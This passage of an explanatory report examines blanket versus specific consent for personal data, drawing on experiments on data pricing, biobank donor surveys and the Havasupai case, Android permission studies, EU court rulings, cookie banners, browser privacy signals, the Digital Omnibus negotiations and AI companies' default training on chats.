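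Lin measured both in an experiment with 2,583 people, who first answered a market research survey that included personal questions. Lin then asked which answers they would share with a smartwatch company, usually in return for a better chance of winning a gift card. For some, the reward depended only on how much they shared. For others, it was larger if the data showed a high income or plans to buy a digital device, so what they revealed about themselves affected their reward.

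When the content of people's answers had no consequences, the average price they put on their data was low, from $0.14 for gender to $2.37 for information about their children. But prices varied widely between people. To get data on purchase plans from 97.5% of people, the company would have had to pay each of them $5.08. The average price for a full profile was $10.34, but the company would have had to pay each person $29.72 to get one from the same proportion.

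Wealthier participants had more to gain by revealing their incomes but also a stronger intrinsic wish for privacy. This counts against the idea that people who refuse to share must have something to hide. Participants' expectations about the reward matched the real scheme on average, though the estimates are imprecise. Lin had explained the scheme in plain language, and it involved one company and one purpose. People may be able to take account of consequences when someone states them clearly, but few privacy policies state them that clearly.

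If someone's privacy preferences were purely intrinsic, one agreement covering many uses of the same data might suit her quite well, because her reasons would not depend on the use. The more instrumental her preferences are, the less a company can learn from an old answer about a new purpose. Lin's dollar values also depend on the method. For the main results, Lin required people to opt in and offered them a reward for sharing. The gift-card experiment suggests that asking the same people to pay for privacy would have produced lower figures.

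### Why separate questions do not solve the problem

Privacy preferences depend on who receives the data and why, which is a reason to ask about each use separately. But answers also depend on how a question is asked, and this weakens the remedy because every new question has its own default, order and page design. A company that replaced one blanket agreement with ten specific ones could choose all ten defaults. The 42% of shoppers who would keep whichever card they held suggest how much those defaults could matter.

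Giving people a choice can make them less careful. According to *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Brandimarte and colleagues found that participants who could decide which of their survey answers would be published disclosed more sensitive information. People who control what is published still can't control everything a recipient might do with it, so their added confidence may be misplaced.

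People's answers also depend on why they think they are being offered a choice. In *Trust, Heuristic Decision-Making, and the Design of Behaviorally-Aware Online Privacy Regulation*, Sprigman and Tontrup ran experiments with participants from the University of Münster, who could collect their pay anonymously in cash or give their bank details for a transfer. Participants were less likely to give the details if they learned that the researchers had to offer the cash option. Those who believed the researchers had offered it voluntarily apparently took this as a sign of good intentions. In a second experiment, participants who believed the protection was voluntary gave financial details just as readily to a researcher with only a Gmail address as to researchers with a known university and publications. Participants who knew the protection was compulsory did distinguish between the two. A law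 that requires a privacy option might therefore work better if the request mentions that the law requires it.

Some ways of asking are also more neutral than others. Leaving both boxes empty pushes people less than ticking one in advance, and varying the order of the options keeps any one of them from always benefiting from its position. Neither method shows what an undecided person really wants, because she may not have a settled view.

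On the view that consent is a permission, a shopper who keeps the tracked card has allowed the researchers to track her, even if she would have refused had she been given the other card. But Dougherty holds that the limits of consent depend on the evidence available to the recipient. If so, a company that has compared several versions of its consent screen cannot treat every yes as equally good evidence of what people meant to allow, because it knows roughly how many yeses each design adds.

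## Blanket permission in practice: medical research and phone apps

People who give blood to a biobank usually sign one form, and researchers may then use the samples for decades. Similarly, a phone user may tap "allow" once, and an app can then look up her location thousands of times. In both fields, researchers have compared that one answer with what the same people say about particular uses. This tests blanket consent more directly than comparing people's general comfort with doctors and police.

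### One signature for any study

Biobanks can rarely tell donors which studies will use their samples. Under broad consent, donors agree to any future study that the biobank approves. Under tiered consent, they choose which kinds of study to allow. Under dynamic consent, the biobank asks them again as studies arise. Some writers use "blanket consent" only for agreements with no oversight, but here the term includes broad consent, because one signature covers every approved study.

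In *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) tested how well that signature reflects what donors want. In June 2014 they surveyed 1,599 American adults from a nationally representative panel, 60% of those they had contacted. Respondents read about a fictional biobank whose future projects could not be predicted. A committee would check that each study was well designed, protected donors' privacy and would help society. Under these terms, 68% said they would donate tissue and medical information "for any research study that it allows, without further consent from me".

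Next, the researchers explained that some studies might conflict with donors' religious, cultural or philosophical beliefs. They described seven kinds of research in random order and asked, for each, whether respondents would still give blanket consent if their samples might be used for it.

| Possible use of the sample | Still willing to give blanket consent |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 68% |
| Stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
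| Growing human organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| The evolution of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Genes linked to violence | 58.1% |
| Vaccines against biological weapons | 56.5% |
| Patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

Willingness fell significantly for every use except stem cells. Of the people who had agreed at the start, 70.4% refused in at least one of the seven cases. About a fifth of the whole sample agreed both at the start and in all seven cases.

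The 70.4% figure probably overstates how many people had settled objections. If each willing person had a 5% chance of giving a stray "no" to each question, about 30% would refuse at least once across the seven questions. The researchers also chose topics that others had already found contentious, and three of the seven descriptions mentioned a drawback, such as the risk that research on violence might increase prejudice. But stray answers cannot explain the 18.5-point fall for abortion research, which means at least a quarter of the willing respondents changed their minds when they heard about it. The survey may also miss some objections, since someone who disliked a use but thought the biobank worthwhile overall would still have said yes.

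These results support the third premise, that people's preferences vary among the uses one agreement covers. They also reveal a motive outside Lin's two kinds of privacy preference. A donor who objects to abortion research objects to its purpose. Biobanks remove names from samples, so she is not keeping a secret or avoiding a loss to herself. De Vries and colleagues call such concerns "non-welfare interests" and note that US research rules, which mainly protect people from harm, do not cover them.

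Willingness also varied between groups, as it did among the Vermont students. At the start, 71% of white respondents and 49% of Black respondents would have donated. People who refused were more worried that someone unauthorised would see their information, even though they had read that a committee would protect their privacy.

### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai are a Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. In 1989 some of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was increasing in their community. Martin enlisted the geneticist Therese Markow, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, a paper on research with American Indian and Alaska Native peoples. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* reports that the tribal council authorised a study of whether the disease had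 a genetic link. The researchers began collecting blood in 1990. Their consent form was broader, allowing them to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders".

They did not find the link. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migrations. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of the other uses at a dissertation presentation.

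Tribe members sued for a total of $75 million. They put the number of samples at nearly 400, from more than 180 donors, according to *Informed consent process at center of another suit*. Markow denied wrongdoing. A lower court dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not followed Arizona's rules on giving notice of a claim, as the Arizona Court of Appeals recorded in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation*. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, point out that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to store samples and use them later.

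According to one account, all the donors signed the form, but according to another, the researchers never sought written informed consent. If the donors did sign, the form still does not seem to cover the migration studies, because they were not about the causes of a disorder. The schizophrenia research is a harder case because the form's wording covers it. But in Dougherty's view, the researchers also had to consider the other evidence of what donors meant to permit, and they knew that the tribe had come to them about diabetes and that its council had approved diabetes research.

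The dispute also shows the limits of relying on what most people accept. In the national survey, willingness fell by only four points when the research might cover the evolution of ethnic groups. A biobank that consulted that average would have seen little reason to warn anyone, yet the Havasupai sued partly over migration research.

### Do donors want to be asked each time?

Defenders of broad consent reply that donors would rather sign once than keep answering requests. The same national survey partly supports this. In *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016), respondents judged five policies and named the worst.

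| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket consent | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| Blanket consent with a warning about moral concerns | 28.1% | 4.2% |
| Blanket consent with information on studies and a right to withdraw | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| Blanket consent with a list of research types to exclude | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| A request for every study | 43.0% | 45.0% |

Slightly more people named a request for every study as the worst policy than named blanket consent. The gap was wider among people who had been willing to donate under blanket consent, and so are the most likely donors. Of these, 53% named repeated requests and 31% named blanket consent. Among people who had been unwilling, 54% named blanket consent and 26% repeated requests. People who disliked blanket consent most had also objected to more of the seven uses (3.6 on average, against 2.1 for those who most disliked repeated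 requests). The reply is therefore roughly right about people who would sign a broad form anyway, but it overlooks people who are put off by the form.

A similar bias affects *Attitudes of blood and plasma donors towards biobanking for longitudinal health research*, a survey of 409 people who were already donors. About 99% said they would definitely or probably let a biobank keep what was left of their donations, though 73% had never heard of a biobank or were unsure what it was.

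People may also sign a form they dislike. A third of the people who would donate under blanket consent called it an unacceptable policy. They may have been thinking of other donors, or valued the research more than they minded the terms.

A review that De Vries and colleagues cite found slight majorities for broad consent when surveys offered no other option, but only minority support when people could also choose tiered or study-by-study consent. The wording of their own survey may have favoured the middle options. Respondents read that repeated requests might tire donors, be expensive and make many studies impossible, while the only drawback given for the warning was that some people might not donate.

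Few people strongly opposed the middle options, although tiered consent was unacceptable to more people than a simple warning or a right to withdraw. The description of tiered consent included the possibility that it would leave less money for research. De Vries and colleagues conclude that biobanks should keep blanket consent for practical reasons but warn donors about objectionable uses, publish plain descriptions of current studies and explain how to withdraw.

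### One tap for every later request

Phone apps allow a closer test, because researchers can watch the later uses as they happen. Android 5.1 and earlier listed an app's permissions at installation, and the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. Android 6.0 replaced this with ask-on-first-use, in which the phone shows a prompt the first time an app tries to access something sensitive, such as location or contacts. The answer applies whenever the same app asks for the same thing, unless the user changes it in the settings. Someone might allow location access so that an app can find a nearby shop, and the app could later use her location for advertising.

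Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied what apps did with such access. They gave 36 people modified phones to use for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. Three quarters of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running. They then showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a request, and asked whether they would have blocked the request.

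Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests, including 29% of those made while the app was visible and 43% of those made while it was in the background. Their usual reason was that the app did not seem to need the data for its function. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. As with Westin's categories, scores on two general privacy scales did not significantly predict how much people would block, though 36 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

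In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues measured how well a person's first answer to a permission request predicted later ones. For an average of 32 days in early 2016, 131 people used phones that asked them, about once a day, whether they would have allowed a request an app had just made. Their answers did not block anything. They wanted to deny 60% of the requests they were asked about.

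For the median participant, the first answer about an app and a type of data matched 84.6% of the later ones. A blanket yes at installation would have matched only 25%. The match rate differed between two groups, which the researchers called Defaulters and Contextuals. Defaulters, 53% of participants, denied either at most a tenth of requests or at least nine tenths, and their first answers matched later ones 93.3% of the time. Contextuals gave more mixed answers, and their first answers matched only 64.5% of the time. Some of this difference follows from the definition, since people who give mixed answers will contradict their first ones more often.

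Contextuals were more likely to refuse when the requesting app was not visible. The app on screen also helped predict answers, even when a different app made the request. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest that people may be warier while using a banking app than while playing a game.

One obvious remedy, asking separately about visible and background requests, made almost no difference to accuracy in a simulation. Accuracy went from 84.6% to 83.3%, and stayed at 64% for Contextuals, while the number of prompts rose from about 12 to 16 per person. Either something other than visibility influenced many of the Contextuals' answers, or they answered partly at random. More detailed questions therefore do not always measure people's preferences better.

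### Letting software predict the answer

Apps made a sensitive request every few seconds, too often to ask the user about each one. Wijesekera and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict whether a user would allow a request. It used the type of data, whether the app was visible, and how often the user had refused in similar circumstances.

After 12 prompts, the model was right 96.8% of the time, against 84.6% for ask-on-first-use. Most of that accuracy came from Defaulters, whose choices it predicted almost perfectly after six prompts. For Contextuals it cut errors by 43% but still got roughly one prediction in five wrong. A version trained on the other 130 people, with no answers from the person whose choices it was predicting, was right only 56% of the time for Contextuals. Other people's choices were also a weak guide in Guo and colleagues' study.

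All of these answers were hypothetical, and refusing had no consequences. In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) enforced 37 people's refusals on their phones for a week. When the phone denied a request, it usually gave the app harmless substitute data so that the app would keep working. An app refused access to the microphone, for instance, received a recording of whale song.

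People now denied only 24% of requests. The difference from 60% may mean that people refuse less when refusing could stop an app from working properly, but the studies also covered different people and different permissions. More than half of the prompts in the earlier study were about scans of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where someone is.

The first answer matched later ones 80% of the time for the median participant. Two thirds of the errors let an app have data the person wanted to withhold. The classifier running on the phone was right 90% of the time, and a version run afterwards on a more powerful computer was right 95% of the time. But neither classifier was much better than ask-on-first-use at recognising refusals. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of real refusals caught, ask-on-first-use got 0.45 and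 the two classifiers got 0.50 and 0.51. The classifiers improved much more on requests that people wanted to allow.

Nearly a third of participants did not know that their answer to a prompt also applied to later uses. One expected it to cover "just that one use". On Manson's account, people must know what kind of act they are permitting, so it is doubtful that these users permitted the later uses.

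### Phone permissions now

These studies describe phones from 2014 to 2017, and small classifiers that predate the language models now able to make similar predictions. Android has since adopted several of the distinctions that mattered to participants. According to Android Developers, Google's documentation for app makers, prompts for location, camera or microphone access have included the option "Only this time" since version 11, and the system withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that go unused for a few months. Google's *Change app permissions on your Android phone* says that, in the settings, users can allow an app access only while it is in use, make it ask every time, or deny it access. For location, they can also allow access all the time.

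Android 17, released in June 2026, lets users grant still narrower permissions. They can share selected contacts instead of their whole address book and give an app their precise location temporarily (Chau, 2026, *Check out what's new in Android 17*). App makers can include a button that grants precise location for one session when tapped. An indicator now appears whenever a non-system app uses location (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026, *Redefining Location Privacy*).

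A person can now refuse background access and still use a map, which the original ask-on-first-use system did not allow. None of these options limits what an app does with location data. An app with permission to read location while it is open may use it to show the weather or to choose an advertisement, and the prompt is the same for both.

### Where no committee reviews later uses

People who agree to a web service's terms don't get the committee promised to respondents in the biobank survey. Even with that committee, respondents were less willing when they heard about particular uses. There is little reason to expect preferences to vary less when a company alone decides how to use the data. De Vries and colleagues argue that moral concerns about samples should extend to data. The use in their survey closest to ordinary web business, making profits for companies, reduced willingness by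 about 13 points. People would probably object less to a web service's routine uses of data, such as fixing faults, than to the seven contentious kinds of research.

The 68% acceptance rate for blanket consent is weaker evidence about web services, because respondents could refuse the hypothetical biobank without losing anything, whereas people who refuse Meta's terms lose their accounts.

The phone studies bear on the second premise, that a blanket agreement applies one answer to many uses. With ask-on-first-use, the answer covered only one app and one type of data, yet for the median participant it was wrong for 15% to 20% of later requests. Meta's agreement covers many types of data, recipients and purposes, so its single answer should match users' preferences less well. The remedies from the phone studies are harder to apply to web services. Android can block a request because it sits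 between the app and the data, but a web service already holds the data, and the user's browser cannot detect when the company uses it in a new way, let alone ask the user about it.

One answer per app was nearly enough for about half of the participants in the 2017 study, the Defaulters. But many Defaulters wanted to refuse almost everything, and a blanket yes at installation matched the median Defaulter's wishes only 6% of the time. A single answer would have suited them only if they could refuse permission and keep the app.

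## Specific consent, consent fatigue and browser-wide choices in privacy law

In principle, European law already lets people refuse some uses of their data and keep the service. The GDPR requires judges to take "utmost account" of whether a company made its service depend on consent to uses the service doesn't need. This is one of several conditions for valid consent, which together come close to banning blanket consent.

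### What the GDPR requires

Consent is freely given only if the person has a real choice and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. It is specific if it relates to a stated purpose, so an organisation with three purposes generally needs separate consent for each. It is informed if the person knows at least who wants the data and why. It is unambiguous if they have said or done something that shows agreement, which rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. Under the regulation's preamble, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people cannot consent separately to different uses of their data where that would be appropriate.

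Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. This rule bears on the fourth premise of the argument against blanket consent, that people cannot easily correct a mismatch afterwards. An organisation with no other legal ground for keeping the data must erase it on request and tell everyone it passed the data to, unless telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That exception matters most when the data has already gone to dozens of advertising firms, which is also when people most need the recipients to be told.

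Purpose limitation applies whether or not an organisation relies on consent. The organisation must state its purposes when it collects the data and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, it must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context of collection, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards. A shop that holds an address for delivering a sofa could probably use it to warn the buyer of a fire risk, but not sell it to an insurer. The test is based on what people in general could expect, so, like any shared default, it may not match what a particular buyer wants.

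The GDPR is less strict about scientific research. It treats reusing data for research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, given suitable safeguards, and its preamble lets people consent to whole areas of research. European biobanks can therefore still use fairly broad consent forms.

### How a bundled yes fails in court

In 2013 the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery. Entrants typed in a postcode and reached a page with fields for their name and address and two tick boxes. The first box was empty, and ticking it let sponsors and partners contact the entrant by post, phone, email or text. A link led to a list of 57 companies, and if the entrant did not choose among them, Planet49 could choose up to 30 for her. The second box was already ticked. It allowed an analytics service to place cookies, small files that a site stores on a visitor's device, and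 use them to track her browsing for advertising. Entrants had to tick at least the first box to take part.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 1 October 2019 that a pre-ticked box did not produce consent to cookies, because nobody can tell whether a person who left it ticked agreed or didn't read it. It also held that consent must relate to the particular use of data, and that a company cannot infer it from a person's wish for something else. Pressing a button to enter a lottery therefore did not count as agreeing to cookies. The court did not decide whether a company may require people to agree to be contacted as a condition of entry, because the German court had not asked.

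On 4 July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Meta had combined people's Facebook activity with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. The Court held that users must be free to refuse individual data uses that the service does not need, without having to give up the service. If necessary, the company must offer them an equivalent version without those uses, "for an appropriate fee". The Court also thought people should be able to consent separately to the use of data from inside and outside Facebook.

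The wording about a fee left Meta room to bundle consent again. In November 2023 it began offering Europeans a version of Facebook and Instagram without advertisements for €9.99 a month on the web, so users had to either pay or accept all the advertising uses of their data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded in April 2024 that large platforms offering only those two options would in most cases not obtain valid consent. A year later the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the same model under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

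EU law thus rejects the design that the second premise describes, in which one answer covers many uses. It protects separate choices about purposes more strongly than separate choices about recipients. A banner can ask a single question about "personalised advertising" on behalf of hundreds of companies if it names them somewhere. Someone who minds a data broker using her data, but not a newspaper's own advertising department, gives one answer for both unless she opens the list and chooses company by company.

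### One question or ten

Separate consent questions help only if people think about them. Suppose a site has ten uses for a visitor's data, and she would accept three and refuse seven. If she has to accept or refuse all ten together, her best answer is to refuse, which blocks three uses she would have accepted. Ten separate questions let her avoid those three mistakes if she answers each one carefully.

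Now suppose she stops thinking partway through and presses whichever button is brightest. If that button is "Accept", she will be wrong seven times out of ten. Answering five of the questions this way leads to 3.5 mistakes on average, more than the three she would make with one careful no to everything. If the brightest button is "Refuse", she will be wrong only three times in ten, so even if she never thinks at all, she makes three mistakes, the same as with the blanket no.

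Consent fatigue harms people most when the easiest answer is one they would not have chosen. For someone who would accept nine out of ten uses of their data, a bright "Refuse" button would do more harm than a bright "Accept" button.

### What banners cost and how they are built

Most of the consent requests Europeans see come from an older law than the GDPR. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, in force since 2002, covers storing information on a person's device or reading information from it. A site needs consent for this unless the storage is necessary to transmit a message or to provide a service the person has asked for. Sites cannot rely on legitimate interest instead, which is why so many show a cookie banner.

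Most people don't have time to read the privacy policies behind consent banners. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated that an American would need about 201 hours a year to read once the policy of every website they visited. When Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network, 74% skipped its privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read.

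Dismissing a consent banner takes little time. The compliance firm Legiscope estimated in 2024 that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year dismissing them, assuming about a thousand banners per person and five seconds for each. That is less than an hour and a half per person a year, so the larger problem is probably the quality of the answers, since five seconds is too short to consider a list of advertising partners.

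The design of consent banners has a large effect on whether people consent. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 11.8% of the banners examined on popular British websites met minimal legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Consent may have fallen because people refused particular uses they disliked, or because they found a long list tiresome and skipped it.

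In January 2022 the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them.

Acceptance rates vary widely with the design of the consent banner. According to noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, manipulative designs produce consent rates of up to 90%, although only 3% to 10% of users want companies to track them online. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reported both figures in June 2026. Utz and colleagues tested banners on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors in 2019. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies if sites left consent boxes unticked and asked about each purpose.

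None of these numbers measures how many people would agree after reflection. The 90% includes people who could not find how to refuse, and the 0.1% leaves out people who would not have minded but had no reason to tick anything. The 3% to 10% measures how many people want tracking in general, and people often agree to things they don't want. Still, no stable preference about cookies could produce both 90% and 0.1%, so the recorded choices must depend in large part on the banners themselves.

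### One answer sent to every site

The opposite remedy is to ask people for their privacy choice once and send it to every site they visit. A browser or device setting that does this is called a preference signal. The best-established one is Global Privacy Control.

1. The person turns the setting on, or installs a browser that has it on from the start, as Brave does.
2. Each time the browser requests a page, it adds one line to the technical information that accompanies the request. The line has a single possible value, 1, which means that the person does not want the site to sell or share her data.
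3. The site reads the line, with no banner and no click.
4. In California, the business must treat the signal as a valid request to opt out of the sale of her data and of its sharing for advertising across different sites. This applies to that browser, and to her account if the business knows who she is.
5. If she had earlier told this business that it could sell her data, it must follow the signal but may point out the conflict and ask whether she wants to make an exception.

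California has enforced this. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Until recently, most people had no such setting because Google's Chrome and Apple's Safari did not include one. A Californian law signed in October 2025 requires every browser to offer it from 1 January 2027, where an ordinary user can find it.

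The signal is structured much like blanket consent. One answer goes to a bookshop, a newspaper, a dating site and a pharmacy, and stays in force until the person changes it. It therefore relies on that person's preferences being stable across recipients and over time. It relies less on stability across purposes, because it covers only selling and sharing and leaves each company free to use the data itself.

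The assumption that preferences are stable is less risky for commercial tracking than it sounds. A preference signal mostly reaches companies, and for every kind of company, at most a quarter of the Vermont students' answers were on the comfortable side. A browser-wide refusal would have suited most of those students, as well as the Defaulters in the phone studies, who wanted to refuse nearly everything.

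Blanket refusal also differs from blanket consent in law and in ethics. The GDPR requires consent to be specific but sets no such condition for refusal. On the permission view, a refusal releases nobody from a duty, so its exact scope matters less. If a refusal is mistaken, the person misses something she would have accepted, such as a discount or more relevant advertisements, which she can correct by making an exception.

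Global Privacy Control sends a single value, so the signal itself cannot express exceptions. A browser could stop sending it to sites the person picks, but each site would still get one answer for all purposes. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) describes a more detailed signal, Advanced Data Protection Control, which lets a person opt in to particular purposes and particular companies. The Vienna University of Economics developed it with civil society groups including noyb.

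A detailed signal brings back the original dilemma, however, because someone has to fill in the details. If sites can ask for exceptions whenever they like, they will replace the consent requests that the signal removed with requests to override it. A person could manage a general refusal with five exceptions a year, but having to dismiss an exception request on every site would be no better than dismissing cookie banners.

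### The Digital Omnibus

Europe has spent the past year arguing over whether to adopt such a signal. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several EU laws at once. One of its stated aims was to "limit consent fatigue" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The bill's clause on training AI without consent has attracted more attention, but its cookie rules bear directly on whether to ask people for consent many times or once.

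The Commission wanted to move the cookie rule from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR and add a new Article 88b. Once technical standards existed, websites and apps would have had to accept and respect consent or refusal sent automatically by the user's software. The duty on sites would have applied after 24 months, and larger browser makers would have had 48 months to build the setting that sends these choices. Media companies would have been exempt. A site that received a refusal would have had to wait six months before asking again about the same purpose.

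According to PPC Land, the Commission's version would still have let people make exceptions by giving or refusing consent for a single site or purpose. The exemption for media companies was more awkward, because someone whose browser sent a refusal to every site would still have faced banners on news sites, which depend heavily on advertising.

An EU bill becomes law only if the Council, which represents the member states, and the elected Parliament agree on it. A Council draft of 18 June 2026 deleted Article 88b. noyb says Germany, France and Poland pushed for the deletion after lobbying by Google and others. Nineteen organisations, businesses and academics published an open letter on 10 September asking for the article to be restored. Rijo notes that the signatories mostly oppose the rest of the bill, but they called Article 88b the one simplification in the bill that would benefit people.

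The member states did not restore it. They agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the press release announcing it. The fullest account of the terms is by Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. The cookie rule would stay in the ePrivacy Directive, and neither browsers nor websites would have to support a signal. The Council's text relies on three other measures:

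- Sites could skip the question for a longer list of purposes, including security, anonymous statistics about their own visitors, and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page's content.
- Where a site does ask, people must be able to refuse with one click.
- After a refusal, the site must wait at least four months before asking again about the same purpose.

Each measure deals with a different part of the dilemma. The list of exemptions removes questions to which most people would presumably say yes, so it acts as a shared default. This should do little harm for purposes such as protecting a device from attack, but it may go further than some people like. Rudl (2026) warns in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that having fewer banners would make tracking easier in some cases. One-click refusal makes people less likely to consent out of fatigue.

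The waiting period after a refusal determines how often a site can ask for consent again. A site that someone visits every day could ask three times a year under the Council's text and twice a year under the Commission's, which sets a six-month wait. Germany wanted three months, which would allow four requests a year, with exceptions that would let services ask sooner. Under the Council's rule, someone who regularly visits a hundred sites and always refuses would still get up to 300 requests a year.

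### What each side says about the signal

noyb's case is that the banner is a tool for manipulating people and that software could answer for them. Its chairman, Max Schrems, says the tracking industry wants to keep the ability to influence users' choices directly. CADE's *noyb says EU Council move could keep cookie banners* compares the signal to a browser's language setting, which already tells every site whether to show a page in French or German. The comparison helps to explain the technology, but it flatters the signal, because a person's language rarely depends on who is asking.

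The advertising industry's arguments are mostly economic. A March 2026 study by Implement Consulting Group, commissioned by Google, estimated that a choice made once in the browser would cut consent rates by 60% to 65%. European businesses would lose €40 billion to €50 billion a year in revenue from advertising, because advertisers would have to rely more on less precisely targeted ads. The study drew on the effects of Apple's rule that apps must ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. After Apple introduced the rule, the share of traffic that companies could track fell by about 45 percentage points in seven EU countries.

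noyb calls the study's figures far-fetched, because they assume a central switch that turns off all consent-based advertising, whereas the Commission's text kept separate choices for each site. That is a fair objection to the total. But the study also concedes something to noyb. If consent falls by more than half once refusing becomes easy, much of the present consent depends on refusing being hard. On a site at noyb's top rate of 90%, a fall of 60% to 65% would leave between about 32% and 36% still saying yes, several times the share that noyb believes want tracking. The right figure may lie somewhere between the two, and neither side has measured it directly.

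Business groups make a better argument from the GDPR. A joint paper from Polish business chambers, published by the employers' confederation Lewiatan, accepts that a browser signal can communicate a refusal to every site but doubts that it can communicate valid consent, since consent has to be specific and informed. This is right, and it follows from the Planet49 ruling. A browser set to accept everything would give blanket consent in advance, on a larger scale than any website's. But the argument doesn't apply to refusals, so the obvious response is to let the signal refuse by default and require a specific request for each consent.

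The same paper warns that the signal would give the few companies that make popular browsers control over consent. This is a real risk because a browser maker would choose the default and the wording, which also affect how people answer banners. But Google, which makes the most popular browser, opposed the plan, so it apparently expected to lose more from fewer people consenting than it would gain from running the setting. The chambers also point out that browsers cannot check what a site does with data, which is equally true of banners, and that people now reach many services through apps and connected devices. The last objection is a reason to include signals from phones and other devices, which the open letter also asked for.

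Publishers worry about losing the revenue that pays for journalism. The exemption in the Commission's draft might have helped them, since only they could have kept asking for consent from people whose browsers had already refused it. The chambers' paper nevertheless predicts a substantial fall in publishers' income. The chambers want fewer purposes to require consent, so that fraud prevention, wider audience statistics and marketing to existing customers could rely on other legal grounds. Most people would probably accept fraud checks, but the case for a shared default is less obvious for marketing, where consent is sought because customers disagree.

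### Where the bill stands

Parliament could still bring the signal back, but its two lead negotiators disagree about what the bill is for. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejecting any compromise on data protection, and Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, calling for a real deregulation agenda. They had more than 1,500 amendments from other members to work through and planned to settle Parliament's position in February 2027.

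That date now looks optimistic. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the GDPR, said in November that he hoped for a position in the first quarter of 2027, while an adviser to one member of Parliament expected the talks to run past February. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that negotiations in Parliament had paused because of disputes within the European People's Party, the largest group. Talks with the Council can begin only after Parliament has a position. The Council's text would then give national governments 24 months to write the cookie rules into their own laws, so even a quick agreement in 2027 would leave some Europeans with today's banners until 2029.

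## Consent and the collection of data for training AI systems

European websites must ask before they place an advertising cookie, but AI developers seldom ask before they train a model on what people have written. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. The text, much of which mentions identifiable people, comes mainly from conversations with AI services, posts on platforms, and web pages copied by software. In Europe, developers usually rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for using all three sources, but the notice and choices people get differ by source.

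| Route | Notice | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with an AI service | Privacy policy and settings page, sometimes a pop-up | Turn off a switch that usually starts on |
| Posts on a platform | Privacy policy, and in Europe often a message about the change | Object, or make the posts private |
| Pages copied from the web | Usually nothing addressed to the person | Write to each developer, if she finds out |

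### Chats with an AI service

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began training on consumers' chats by default in 2025. That August it showed existing users a pop-up with a large "Accept" button above a smaller training switch already set to "on". If people left it on, Anthropic could train on their new and resumed chats and keep them for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not affect business customers. Under the Planet49 ruling, leaving a switch on that was already on does not count as consent, so a company that uses one in Europe needs another legal ground for the training.

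OpenAI's equivalent setting for ChatGPT, "Improve the model for everyone", is also on by default for individual accounts and off by default for business ones. Users can open a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on. But OpenAI says that if someone who turned the setting off rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, it may train on the whole conversation.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in their training data. The policies left out essential details, so the findings are often tentative.

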